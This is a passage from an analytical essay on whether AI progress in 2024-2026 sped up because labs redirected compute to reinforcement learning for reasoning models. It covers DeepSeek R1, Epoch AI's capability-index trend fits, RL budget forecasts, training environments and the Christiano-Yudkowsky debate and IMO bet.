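The evidence favors Yue and colleagues' account of ordinary reasoning training on small models. The evidence is weaker for frontier models, which are larger and have had much more reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do.

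### Learning by trial or from a stronger model

DeepSeek compared reinforcement learning with distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate text written by a stronger one. It gave a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and trained another of the same size on 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored 47.0% on AIME and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The distilled model scored 72.6% and 57.2%.

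Distillation worked at the size where DeepSeek's first attempts had failed. A distilled model with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5% on AIME, so models that small can evidently carry out long reasoning. The earlier models were apparently too weak to discover it by trial and error. Yue and colleagues also found that a distilled model solved more problems than its base model, no matter how many attempts each was given.

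The same money could therefore have produced very different results at different companies. A company with only a small base model would have gained less from reinforcement learning than from copying a stronger model's reasoning. But before o1 there was no such model, so the first lab to succeed needed a base model strong enough to develop that reasoning through reinforcement learning.

### A method that worked

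A strong base model is no use without a recipe for training it. Epoch AI estimates that the recipe for reasoning training is worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, and calls this measure a compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to earlier models' compute and scores, finds the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, and divides that by the compute the ordinary model used.

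Suppose an ordinary model scores 50%, and the curve predicts 73% for ten times as much pretraining. If the reasoning version scores 73%, its compute-equivalent gain is 10. If the curve were half as steep, reaching 73% would take 100 times as much pretraining, and the gain would be 100. The gain therefore depends heavily on the curve, which Epoch AI has to fit to only a few models.

Epoch AI thinks a tenfold gain is plausibly larger than the gain from the Transformer, at least on the math and science tests it used. It also thinks the reasoning models used less than 20% more training compute than their ordinary counterparts. On the invented curve above, 20% more pretraining would raise the score from 50% to 52%. The other 21 points must come from how the lab used the compute, both in training and when the model answers.

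This supports the view that the jump came from a new idea at least as well as the view that it came from new money. A discovery that makes compute ten times as productive would help a lab on almost any budget. But the calculation counts only the compute that went into the finished models, not the experiments that led to the method, so it can't show whether researchers would have found the method sooner with more chips.

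The chips might have gone to another method that looked promising, grading each step of a model's reasoning. DeepSeek cites earlier work on it led by Hunter Lightman, who later helped to build o1. DeepSeek found that a step-by-step grader was good at choosing among finished answers and at guiding a search. But in large-scale training, it found that the benefit didn't justify the extra compute, partly because the grader needed retraining.

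DeepSeek's tree search failed for different reasons. DeepSeek trained both the model and the network that judged partial answers on the search's results, hoping that each round would improve the next. To keep the search manageable, the researchers limited how far it could expand at each point, which could leave the model stuck on mediocre answers. Search still helped a model that had finished training, but it didn't produce the repeated improvement seen in AlphaGo.

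DeepSeek's failures show that a larger budget for "reasoning" in 2022 could easily have gone to methods that later lost out to a simpler one, though DeepSeek cautions that its failures don't prove those methods can't work.

### Longer thinking

Reasoning models also use far more compute each time they answer. Ord has tried to separate this from the effect of training, using Epoch AI's data on two Anthropic models. Like Epoch AI, he assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. The newer model's scores rise in a roughly straight line as the number of tokens it uses multiplies. Ord follows this line back to the number of tokens the older model used. He treats the newer model's lead at that point as the gain from training alone, and attributes the rest of the improvement to longer thinking.

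| Test | Points gained at equal length | Points gained from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Epoch AI got a roughly equal split from the same data by crediting training with all the gains Claude 3.7 Sonnet made with extended thinking off. Even in that mode, the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and Ord counts the benefit of those tokens as longer thinking. He also measures gains in points, while Epoch AI compared them in terms of equivalent compute. Both analyses depend on a single pair of models whose relationship Anthropic has only partly described.

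The main objection to Ord's split is that an untrained model can't make good use of the extra tokens. GPT-4o's score on AIME rose only from 9.3% to 13.4% when DeepSeek let it attempt each question 64 times and took the most common answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the older model in Ord's comparison, rose from 16.0% to 26.7%, while R1 scored 79.8% with a single attempt.

These figures allow a rough check on the mock AIME result, a total gain of 49 points. Training without longer answers added 4 points. More tokens without the training would have added perhaps 11, judging by Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gain from repeated attempts on the real exam. The remaining 34 or so appeared only when the model had both, so crediting them all to inference compute is as arbitrary as crediting them all to reinforcement learning. Ord accepts that the training taught the model to use chains of thought up to 30 times as long,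 so he and his critics disagree more about how to divide the credit than about what happened.

Repeated attempts can get more correct answers from a base model, but they are also a crude way to use compute because the model can't reliably tell which answers are correct. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, the base Qwen model solved 10.2% of new problems with one attempt and 69.1% with 256, but picking out the correct attempt required an answer key. Reasoning training partly replaces the answer key by teaching a model to check its work and discard false starts as it goes.

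Ord's split matters more for costs, because longer answers make each use of the model more expensive. To sell a reasoning model in 2021, a lab would have needed customers willing to pay up to 30 times as much per answer, or to accept a weaker model with shorter reasoning.

### Problems with checkable answers

Pretraining could use text that was already on the internet, but reinforcement learning needs tasks that can be scored reliably. For most kinds of work, somebody has to build both the tasks and the scoring method. Labs call the result an environment, which consists of a task, any software the model needs to do it, and a test that determines the reward.

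Competition math was an exception, because the problems and answers already existed. R1's training used only 26,000 math problems. A lab could have assembled a similar collection in 2021, so a lack of problems doesn't explain why reasoning models arrived so late. The ready supply probably helps explain why their gains were largest in math.

For other tasks, labs now pay outside companies to build environments. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 such companies. Some copy websites such as DoorDash so that models can practice using them, often for about $20,000 a site. The analysts say OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies. At that price, two hundred would cost $4 million, roughly 14 times the cost of all the chip time used for R1's reasoning training. A lab can spread the cost by reusing the copies for later models.

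Coding environments are in the greatest demand. One public project, SWE-rebench, started with 450,000 proposed changes to open-source software. It kept those that fixed a clearly described problem and came with suitable tests. An automated system then installed each program and checked that at least one test failed before the fix and that all the failing tests passed afterwards. Only 21,336 tasks remained, or about one in 21. Developers can make more tasks by adding bugs to working code. Kourabi and Patel believe companies are buying failed startups for their private code.

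In fields such as medicine, law and finance, labs hire professionals to write tasks, model solutions and grading guides. The analysts estimate that Surge, one of the firms that supply these workers, has annual revenue of close to $1 billion, though this includes other kinds of training data. A budget that counts only chips leaves out this spending, which mattered little for R1 but matters a great deal for a lab that wants similar gains in office work.

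DeepSeek's results at successive stages of R1's training suggest that training on math doesn't make models better at everything else. If it did, labs would need fewer environments. In the table, AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard are tests in which another model judges answers to open-ended requests.

| Stage of R1's training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first readable examples | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
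| After reinforcement learning focused on reasoning | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| After more examples, including general ones | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| After reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

Reasoning training raised the AIME score by 15 points, but of the other two scores, one rose slightly and one fell. Both improved sharply only when DeepSeek trained directly for helpfulness.

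Transfer can be limited even between closely related tasks. Sun and colleagues trained models to write programs that simulate a bouncing ball. The models did fairly well on harder versions and on combinations of skills they had practiced separately, but badly when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

Some results suggest more transfer from math and code to other fields. R1 beat DeepSeek's ordinary chatbot on multiple-choice questions in the social sciences and humanities, which surprised its developers. Kourabi and Patel also point to GDPval, an OpenAI test in which experts compare a model's work with a professional's on tasks from 44 occupations. The experts rated GPT-5.2's work at least as good as the professional's about 71% of the time. But by then labs were buying training tasks in many professions, so the score may reflect direct practice more than transfer.

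The first dollars spent on reinforcement learning had an unusually large effect partly because they went to fields that already had collections of problems and easy ways to check the answers.

### Necessary money and scarce money

Labs needed chips to generate and score millions of solutions when training reasoning models, so money was necessary. It was the limiting factor only if more money alone would have brought the gains sooner. In 2021 and 2022, OpenAI seems to have lacked a working training method and perhaps a strong enough base model. A larger training budget would not have directly supplied either.

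The speed with which Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic followed o1 supports the same conclusion. Each could have afforded a run of R1's size before o1 came out. After September 2024 they also knew that the method worked, and they had base models good enough to use it on.

This counts against the simplest version of the underfunding claim, in which a lab could have built o1 in 2022 just by moving chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning. It is still consistent with a narrower version, in which more researchers and more compute for small experiments might have uncovered the recipe earlier. Once the recipe existed, how much compute a lab gave it became a real constraint. Redirecting resources therefore explains how quickly labs exploited the discovery better than it explains when they made it.

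## Whether progress jumped, and what followed when budgets levelled

If labs produced the gains of 2024 and 2025 by moving compute into a small line of research, progress should have sped up when the compute moved, mainly on the skills that labs were training. It should have slowed again once labs were spending about as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, because another tenfold increase would then have been expensive.

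### Four measures and eight curves

In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI looked for faster progress on four measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Epoch AI built the other two measures, one from several math benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, which tests how well models write machine-learning code.

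Combining benchmarks takes some care, because a point on a hard test isn't worth the same as a point on an easy one. For the math index, Epoch AI assumed that a model's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the gap between the model's ability, θ, and the question's difficulty, b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>)

Here a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73% for a model one unit better and 88% for a model two units better. Fitting all models and questions together gives every model an ability score, even if the models took different tests. Epoch AI then rescaled the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150, as they do on the ECI.

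Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was one straight line, which would mean no speed-up. Another used two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, so it could show both a jump and a change of slope. The third was a single line that could bend at one date. The other five steepened gradually, and the most extreme was a hyperbola that rises to infinity on a fixed date. Epoch AI used the logarithm of time horizons, so a straight line on that measure means a constant doubling time.

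A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a less flexible one, so a close fit is weak evidence that the curve is right. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve to early data only and checked how well it predicted the performance of models released over the following six months. It then added one more model to the early data and repeated the test. For the ECI, the first predictions used data up to June 2024.

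Across the ECI, the time horizons and the math index, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Epoch AI's broad conclusions held when it counted only record-setting models, and again when it counted only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. On any one measure, however, some of the gradually steepening curves predicted about as well. The study is good evidence that progress sped up, but it can't establish the new rate precisely.

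A single straight line fit the WeirdML scores best, with no sign of acceleration. WeirdML is also a programming test, so the subject alone can't explain why it differs from benchmarks where progress sped up. Epoch AI suggests that the format might explain it. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, and labs have not concentrated on that setting in recent reinforcement learning. Targeted spending would produce this pattern, with faster gains on tasks that resemble the training and ordinary gains elsewhere. If larger budgets had made models better at everything, progress on WeirdML should have sped up as well.

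This evidence is thin, though, because the WeirdML scores cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a change of pace is hard to detect. Targeting also differs from redirection, since a lab with a growing budget could pay for targeting without taking any chips from pretraining.

### The size of the jump

Epoch AI repeated the comparison for the ECI with data up to September 1, 2026. Record-setting reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and record-setting ordinary models by 6. On September 12, 2024, the day OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the ordinary line at 132.6. The jump was 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the ordinary rate.

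By September 2026 the reasoning line had reached 165, while the ordinary line would have reached about 145 if it had continued. The initial jump accounts for less than a quarter of that 20-point gap, and the reasoning line's steeper slope accounts for the rest. The figure of 145 is a guess. Epoch AI ends the ordinary line at GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and counts every later model as a reasoning model, so nobody can check from these data whether ordinary models would have kept improving at their slower pace.

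The jump is slightly larger for pairs of models that share, or probably share, a base. The scores in this table come from the same dataset, and the last column shows how many years each gain would take at the ordinary rate of progress.

| Ordinary model | Reasoning model | Gain in points | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (133.1) | DeepSeek-R1 (139.7) | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 (134.3) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (141.8) | 7.5 | 1.2 |
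| Qwen3-235B Instruct, July 2025 (139.0) | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 (144.8) | 5.7 | 0.9 |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 (140.6) | Kimi K2 Thinking (146.1) | 5.5 | 0.9 |

Each score's margin of error spans several points, so the four pairs agree more closely than the data justify. The gains also include the benefit of longer answers. Even so, about a year of progress is a reasonable estimate of what reasoning training first added to a finished model's general ability.

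That is modest compared with o1's jump on AIME, but the ECI averages over many skills, while AIME tests one that suits the method especially well. A year is also much less than the jump of over five years that AI Impacts found in computer chess.

The slope matters more for the redirection explanation, because a one-time shift to a neglected method can't keep it steep for two years. Repeated tenfold increases in reinforcement learning could have kept it steep.

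### A speed-up that began before o1

The dates fit that story less well. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted a line with one bend to the 17 models that set ECI records between December 2021 and December 2025. Of the 5,000 dates it tried for the bend, April 8, 2024 fit best, with the rate rising from 8.3 points a year to 15.5. Refitting the line to resampled data gave a 90% interval for the date of March 17, 2023 to August 19, 2024. That whole interval falls before the release of o1-preview on September 12, 2024.

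A line with a bend fitted the ECI clearly, but not overwhelmingly, better than a straight line. The bend fitted better in 90% of 2,000 resampled datasets on a standard test that penalizes extra complexity, and in about 80% on a stricter one. For METR's time horizons, Epoch AI put the bend in October 2024, just after o1-preview, with a speed-up of 40%. The bends in the two measures are therefore six months apart, although both measures cover the same models.

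Part of the early date probably comes from the method. Epoch AI's fitted line could bend but not jump, so if scores jumped in September 2024, the line could reach the higher scores only by starting to climb sooner. The separate lines from September 2026 show how large this effect could be. Going back from o1-preview, the gap between the reasoning line and the ordinary line narrows by about 8 points a year. The gap of 4.7 points therefore closes in seven months, in early February 2024, before any lab had released a reasoning model.

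This cannot be the whole explanation, because ordinary models sped up as well. In the Epoch AI data, the record among ordinary models rose 1.4 points in the 13 months between GPT-4 and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. It then rose 10 points in the ten and a half months to GPT-4.5, a rate of about 11 points a year, not far below the 14 of reasoning models. The average of 6 points a year for ordinary models covers both periods.

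The flat year may reflect how far ahead GPT-4 was more than the pace of the field. Anthropic's Claude 2 came out four months after GPT-4 and scored nearly 7 points lower, so other companies spent much of 2023 catching up. Normal progress after such a lull would look like an acceleration. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. At the low end of that range, the year after its release wouldn't look flat. Some ordinary models from the end of the period may also have been trained on reasoning models' outputs, as DeepSeek-V3 was.

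METR's tests also showed large gains before o1-preview. The time horizons below are the ones Epoch AI used in dating the bend.

| Model | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 19 minutes |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | October 2024 | 30 minutes |
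| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes |

The June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had twice the time horizon of the best GPT-4 model, three months before OpenAI released a reasoning model, and the October version did better than o1-preview. The margins of error are wide (9 to 34 minutes for the June version), but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was clearly competitive on software tasks without writing a long chain of thought.

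Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have been strong at programming because Anthropic and others had already begun training on code with verifiable rewards, without announcing it and without teaching models to think at length. The technique was available, since DeepSeek described GRPO in February 2024. Amodei wrote, in an account that Epoch AI quotes in its data notes, that Anthropic did not use any larger or more expensive model in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its skill can't have come from a bigger one. But no public evidence shows that Anthropic used verifiable rewards for this model, and better pretraining data could also explain its strength in programming.

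This affects how much of the faster progress can be attributed to redirection. If labs were quietly scaling up reinforcement learning from late 2023, the results should have started to show at about the time of the bend in spring 2024. If they weren't, something else had already raised the pace before reasoning models arrived, and part of the steep slope since then is due to that other cause.

### When budgets would meet

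In May 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long compute for reinforcement learning could keep growing faster than overall training compute. OpenAI had gone from o1 to o3 in four months with ten times as much reasoning compute, while the total compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. Reasoning compute is part of that total, so its growth would have to slow to the overall rate once it caught up.

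Growing tenfold every four months means three tenfold increases a year, while growing fourfold a year means about 0.6 of one, because log<sub>10</sub>(4) is about 0.6. The gap therefore closes by 2.4 tenfold steps a year. Epoch AI's estimate for R1 at the time was 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and the largest training runs used about 10<sup>26</sup>, or 167 times as much. That gap is 2.2 tenfold steps, so it would close in about 11 months.

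| Reasoning compute at the start | Time per tenfold increase | Months until it matches the largest runs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 3 months | 8 |
| 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 4 months | 11 |
| 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 5 months | 15 |
| 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | 4 months | 21 |

The last row uses the much lower compute figure implied by DeepSeek's later disclosures. Counting from R1's release, this moves the meeting point from around the end of 2025 to autumn 2026. OpenAI may have started with more compute than DeepSeek, which would make the date earlier again. The starting point is too poorly known for the forecast to date the change to within a few months.

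Once the budgets are equal, reasoning compute takes 20 months to grow tenfold instead of four. If each tenfold increase improves models by the same amount, reinforcement learning contributes a fifth as much progress per year as before.

Epoch AI thought progress might slow at that point, but said that labs could run out of suitable problems sooner, or that better algorithms and data could keep progress fast after compute growth slowed. Ord, writing in October 2025, was more definite. He thought another tenfold increase might bring one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, and that this would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". He calculated what it would take to get a whole GPT generation's worth of improvement from more reinforcement learning. To improve that much on Grok 4, which trained on 200,000 chips, xAI would have to replace every chip with five data centers the size of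 the original and use five years of the world's electricity.

### How close the labs came

Grok 4 was also the first model whose developer claimed to have used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord reads a chart of the two, shown at the model's launch in July 2025, as suggesting that they were equal. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that the company said it had used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as for Grok 3.

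The chart is weak evidence that reinforcement learning used exactly as much compute as pretraining. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, notes that the vertical axis has no labels and warns against treating the chart as precise. In its data notes, Epoch AI gives a range from 10% of pretraining compute, its own estimate for o3, to the 100% shown in the chart. The chart also doesn't show whether xAI was comparing FLOP or chip time, and equal chip time would mean fewer FLOP for reinforcement learning.

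Whatever the true share was, Grok 4 scored 146.9 on the ECI, about the same as o3, which had come out three months earlier and scored 147.1.

Other labs were further from parity. Ord thought in October 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached it but were probably close. Kourabi and Patel disagree about Google, estimating that all training after pretraining used less than 5% as much compute as pretraining for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a larger share for Gemini 3 that was still small by other labs' standards. They put Alibaba's Qwen models at around 5%. Both Gemini models set records on the ECI when they came out in 2025, so if these outside estimates are even roughly right, a lab did not need a large share of reinforcement learning to lead the field.

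Budgets therefore did not all level in the same month across the industry. xAI's may have levelled in mid-2025, while Google still had room for roughly a twentyfold increase at the end of its Gemini 2.5 work. At the pace Epoch AI assumed, a lab at 5% of parity would need about six and a half months to catch up, so one still at that level in January 2026 would have reached parity around July.

### From GPT-5 to late 2026

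GPT-5, from August 2025, is a convenient starting point for the test because it came out just after Grok 4 and its ECI score is fixed at 150. If the faster progress had come only from cheap early increases, and those had ended by then, the pace should have fallen back towards the old rate. The record would have reached about 157 by early September 2026 at 6.4 points a year, the more exact slope of the ordinary line, or 159 at the 8.3 points a year that Epoch AI measured before April 2024.

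The actual figure was 167. Epoch AI gives that score to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its September 2026 page about the model.

| Period | Change in the ECI record | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 136.6 to 150.0 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 150.0 to 162.5 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 150.0 to 167 | 15.8 |

Progress after August 2025 was at least as fast as before, and Astra was not an outlier. Epoch AI's trend, fitted to earlier models, gave 165.3 for Astra's release date, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8.

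This test is less conclusive than it looks, because a real slowdown lasting a few months would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary gap between major releases. Between the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026 and the end of August, the record rose by less than one point, and an observer could have concluded that the slowdown had arrived. Astra then added more than four points at once.

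METR's time horizons can't provide a second check on whether progress slowed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had reached about that level by spring 2026. The figure had been under an hour at the start of 2025, so progress did not stop. Estimates below 16 hours were also imprecise. Epoch AI's data give Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a horizon of just under five hours, with an interval from less than two hours to more than 20.

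The newest models have continued to improve on individual tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 69.9% on a demanding programming benchmark, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the company said the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost.

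Scores on single benchmarks don't translate into ECI points, and companies choose which scores to publish. Even the ECI would not yet separate the two predictions clearly, because the trend for mid-November is about 168, only one point above what GPT-6 Astra had already reached.

By the best available measure, progress did not return to its old pace as soon as predicted. This may be because reinforcement learning was never the main cause of the speed-up, because budgets levelled later than expected, or because something else sustained the faster pace as the easy gains ran out.

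### What could have kept progress fast

Better reinforcement learning methods are the simplest possible explanation. The ScaleRL experiments had already shown that changes to a training recipe can raise its efficiency and the best performance it can reach. A lab whose methods get better each year can keep improving its models even when its compute grows slowly. How much this contributed at the frontier is unknown because labs don't publish their recipes.

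Training on new kinds of tasks may matter as much. Kourabi and Patel describe labs moving from math into coding, healthcare, financial modelling and the use of ordinary office software. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1, but used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub for its later V3.2. Kourabi and Patel believe that purchased training environments played a huge part in improving two other Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6.

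If this explanation is right, progress would still come from redirecting spending, but through a long series of small shifts towards neglected tasks. A lab that has spent heavily on reinforcement learning for math may have spent almost nothing on accounting. When it starts, early gains in accounting are cheap, even though its total reinforcement learning budget is already large. Progress would slow only when few valuable tasks remained or when training environments became too expensive to build.

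Some recent gains don't fit that description neatly. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 improved at controlling robots even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Hindustan Times reports scores of 64.9% for Fable 5.2 and 27.6% for Fable 5.1. The improvement came either from training on other tasks that transferred to robots or from a stronger underlying model.

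Pretraining could have supplied that stronger model. Kourabi and Patel say that Google, Anthropic and xAI all made significant gains by scaling up pretraining in 2025, while OpenAI had problems with its own that it had fixed by January 2026. If GPT-5 was still built on GPT-4o, as they believe, its whole 21-point lead over GPT-4o on the ECI came from later training and longer thinking. Renewed pretraining at OpenAI could have started to produce gains at about the time when cheap increases in reinforcement learning ended. According to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits the model to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

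Growth in total budgets paid for all of this, but it doesn't explain well why progress was faster than before 2024. Training compute was also growing about fourfold a year before then, when the ECI was rising by only 8 points a year. For progress to speed up, either spending must have grown faster or each dollar must have bought more.

AI models may also have begun to speed up the research itself. Faster, Please!'s *What story is Fable telling about the state of AI?* cites Anthropic's June 2026 claim that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше* gives a more relevant figure from a METR report, which found, with many uncertainties, that Anthropic's internal models roughly double the company's rate of AI progress. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI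 rates GPT-6.2 Astra as its first publicly released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

AI assistance on this scale came too late to explain the speed-up of 2024. It could help explain progress in 2026, but if it had doubled the pace at the leading labs while everything else stayed the same, the ECI should have been rising by nearly 30 points a year, and it rose by about 16. The assistance may be too recent to have affected released models, METR's estimate may be too high, or other sources of progress may have weakened and AI assistance made up the difference.

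That last possibility shows why the ECI can't settle the argument. Suppose, with invented figures, that growing reinforcement learning budgets supplied 8 of the 14 points a year in 2025 and everything else supplied 6. When budgets levelled, reinforcement learning's contribution would have fallen to a fifth of that, or 1.6 points. If better pretraining, new methods and AI assistance together rose from 6 points to 12.4, the index would still have climbed by 14, and the chart would show the same straight line as if reinforcement learning had kept supplying 8 points and everything else 6.

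Only 13 record-setting models define the reasoning line, and labs changed several things at once in many of them. Labs also don't disclose how they divided the compute. To measure what reinforcement learning still contributes, a lab would have to train a 2026 base model twice on the same tasks, once with its current reinforcement learning budget and once with a 2025 budget, then compare the two resulting models at equal answer length.

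## Redirection and total spending compared across other cases

Other cases can show whether leaps in funded fields usually follow a shift towards neglected work. Several years before o1, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, predicted that large, sudden gains would come mainly from places where few people had been trying. He holds that progress in a crowded field is smooth because competitors take each easy gain soon after it appears. He defended this view in 2021 against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects AI to advance far more abruptly.

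### The crowded-field argument

In a September 2021 conversation (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Christiano said it is "easier to improve things that people haven't spent much money on". He also predicted that people would spend heavily on every technology that matters for powerful AI. He estimated that spending was then perhaps $1 billion a year and expected it to grow until skilled workers ran short. If he is right on both points, large cheap gains should become rarer as the industry gets richer.

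Their main example was Go. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, a conversation from the following week that also included the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Christiano estimates how far DeepMind got ahead of the trend. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. DeepMind's AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012. That gain would have taken 16 years at the old rate but took about five, which put AlphaZero 11 years ahead. After allowing for faster hardware during play and a rating method that exaggerates gaps at the top, Christiano settles on about ten years. He attributes the leap to how little anyone had invested in Go before. DeepMind put a large team and far more computing power on a problem that single programmers had been working on.

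Yudkowsky doubts that smooth progress is normal. He suspects that people who like smooth graphs look for industries that have them, and he gives examples of small technical differences with very large effects. In a nuclear pile, where each generation of neutrons produces the next, a 0.1% decrease per generation leaves only about 1/22,000 of the neutrons after 10,000 generations, while a 0.1% increase multiplies them about 22,000-fold. He also points out that no cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas appeared a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions.

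He is equally sceptical that investors find good opportunities early. Financial markets reacted late to Covid, he says, although far more people can trade shares than can build advanced AI. An early version of a technology may also exist without producing a result exciting enough to persuade a company's board to spend $100 million on scaling it up. In that case, companies start spending heavily only after a demonstration, and do so all at once, even in an industry with many competitors.

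This last doubt fits what is known about o1. The researchers had worked on reasoning for years, and OpenAI expanded the effort once the results looked good. Christiano's argument explains why a neglected line of research can produce large gains for little money, and Yudkowsky's explains why a rich industry might neglect one for so long.

### The bet on an olympiad gold medal

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a disagreement they could test and found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which gives school students six problems over two days. Christiano set out the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Bronze or silver wouldn't count, because Christiano thought those much more likely. He gave less than a 4%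 chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

Christiano worked out in advance how much the result should matter. If the AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log<sub>2</sub>(16/8), or one bit of evidence, for having given that outcome twice the probability Christiano did. If it did not, Christiano would gain only log<sub>2</sub>(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. A gold medal would also raise Christiano's estimate of the chance of a very abrupt AI takeoff from 30% to 50%. He would take it as a sign that "sociological facts and engineering effort" limit progress more than the steady scaling of models does, which is close to saying that results depend on where people direct their effort.

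But he warned that the bet would provide little evidence about crowded fields, because investment in automated theorem proving had always been low and his argument allows for leaps in such fields.

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced an experimental language model that had solved the first five of the six problems, just enough for gold, but not the sixth, which was the hardest that year. According to a comment under Christiano's post, a prediction market on the question resolved to yes, with his confirmation.

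Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals were a small step. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is brutal. The solved problems were rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the unsolved one was rated 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems at 25 or below. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 in another competition, and Google's specialized AlphaProof system had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 olympiad. The contest therefore had no problem at a difficulty where the new models could have shown a new ability. Epoch AI credits them with greater reliability, since each had only one submission per problem and wrote five proofs without a logical gap. No program can check proofs written in ordinary language, so this was progress outside the easily scored tasks that best suit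 reinforcement learning.

A small step from the models of spring 2025 can still be a large surprise to someone who made a forecast in 2021. Between those dates, math went from an area with little investment to a main focus of labs' training. Christiano's forecast may have been low partly because he misjudged where the money would go. The medals came from general language models, not the theorem-proving programs he had in mind, so the size of the jump also depends on what one counts as the field.

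### Crowded overall, empty in one part

Many people can work in a field while very few work on one part of it. Many companies were building language models in 2023, but few were using verifiable rewards to teach them to reason at length. Similarly, many people had worked on flight by 1903, mostly with balloons and airships, but only a few had worked on powered airplanes.

The crowded-field argument is hard to test because people can choose a field's boundaries after a leap has happened. They can define the field narrowly around the successful method and conclude that it was neglected, but the same leap counts against the argument if they define the field widely enough to include many competitors. The argument is meaningful only if they set the boundaries beforehand. One reasonable choice is to treat all the work that a single budget could have funded as one field. By that definition, reasoning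 and pretraining belong to the same field, because OpenAI could have moved chips from one to the other on any day.

The size of a jump also depends on the measure. Suppose an index averages 20 equally important skills, and a new method brings five years of progress in one of them. The average would rise by only a quarter of a year's progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index likewise dilutes o1's gain on AIME.

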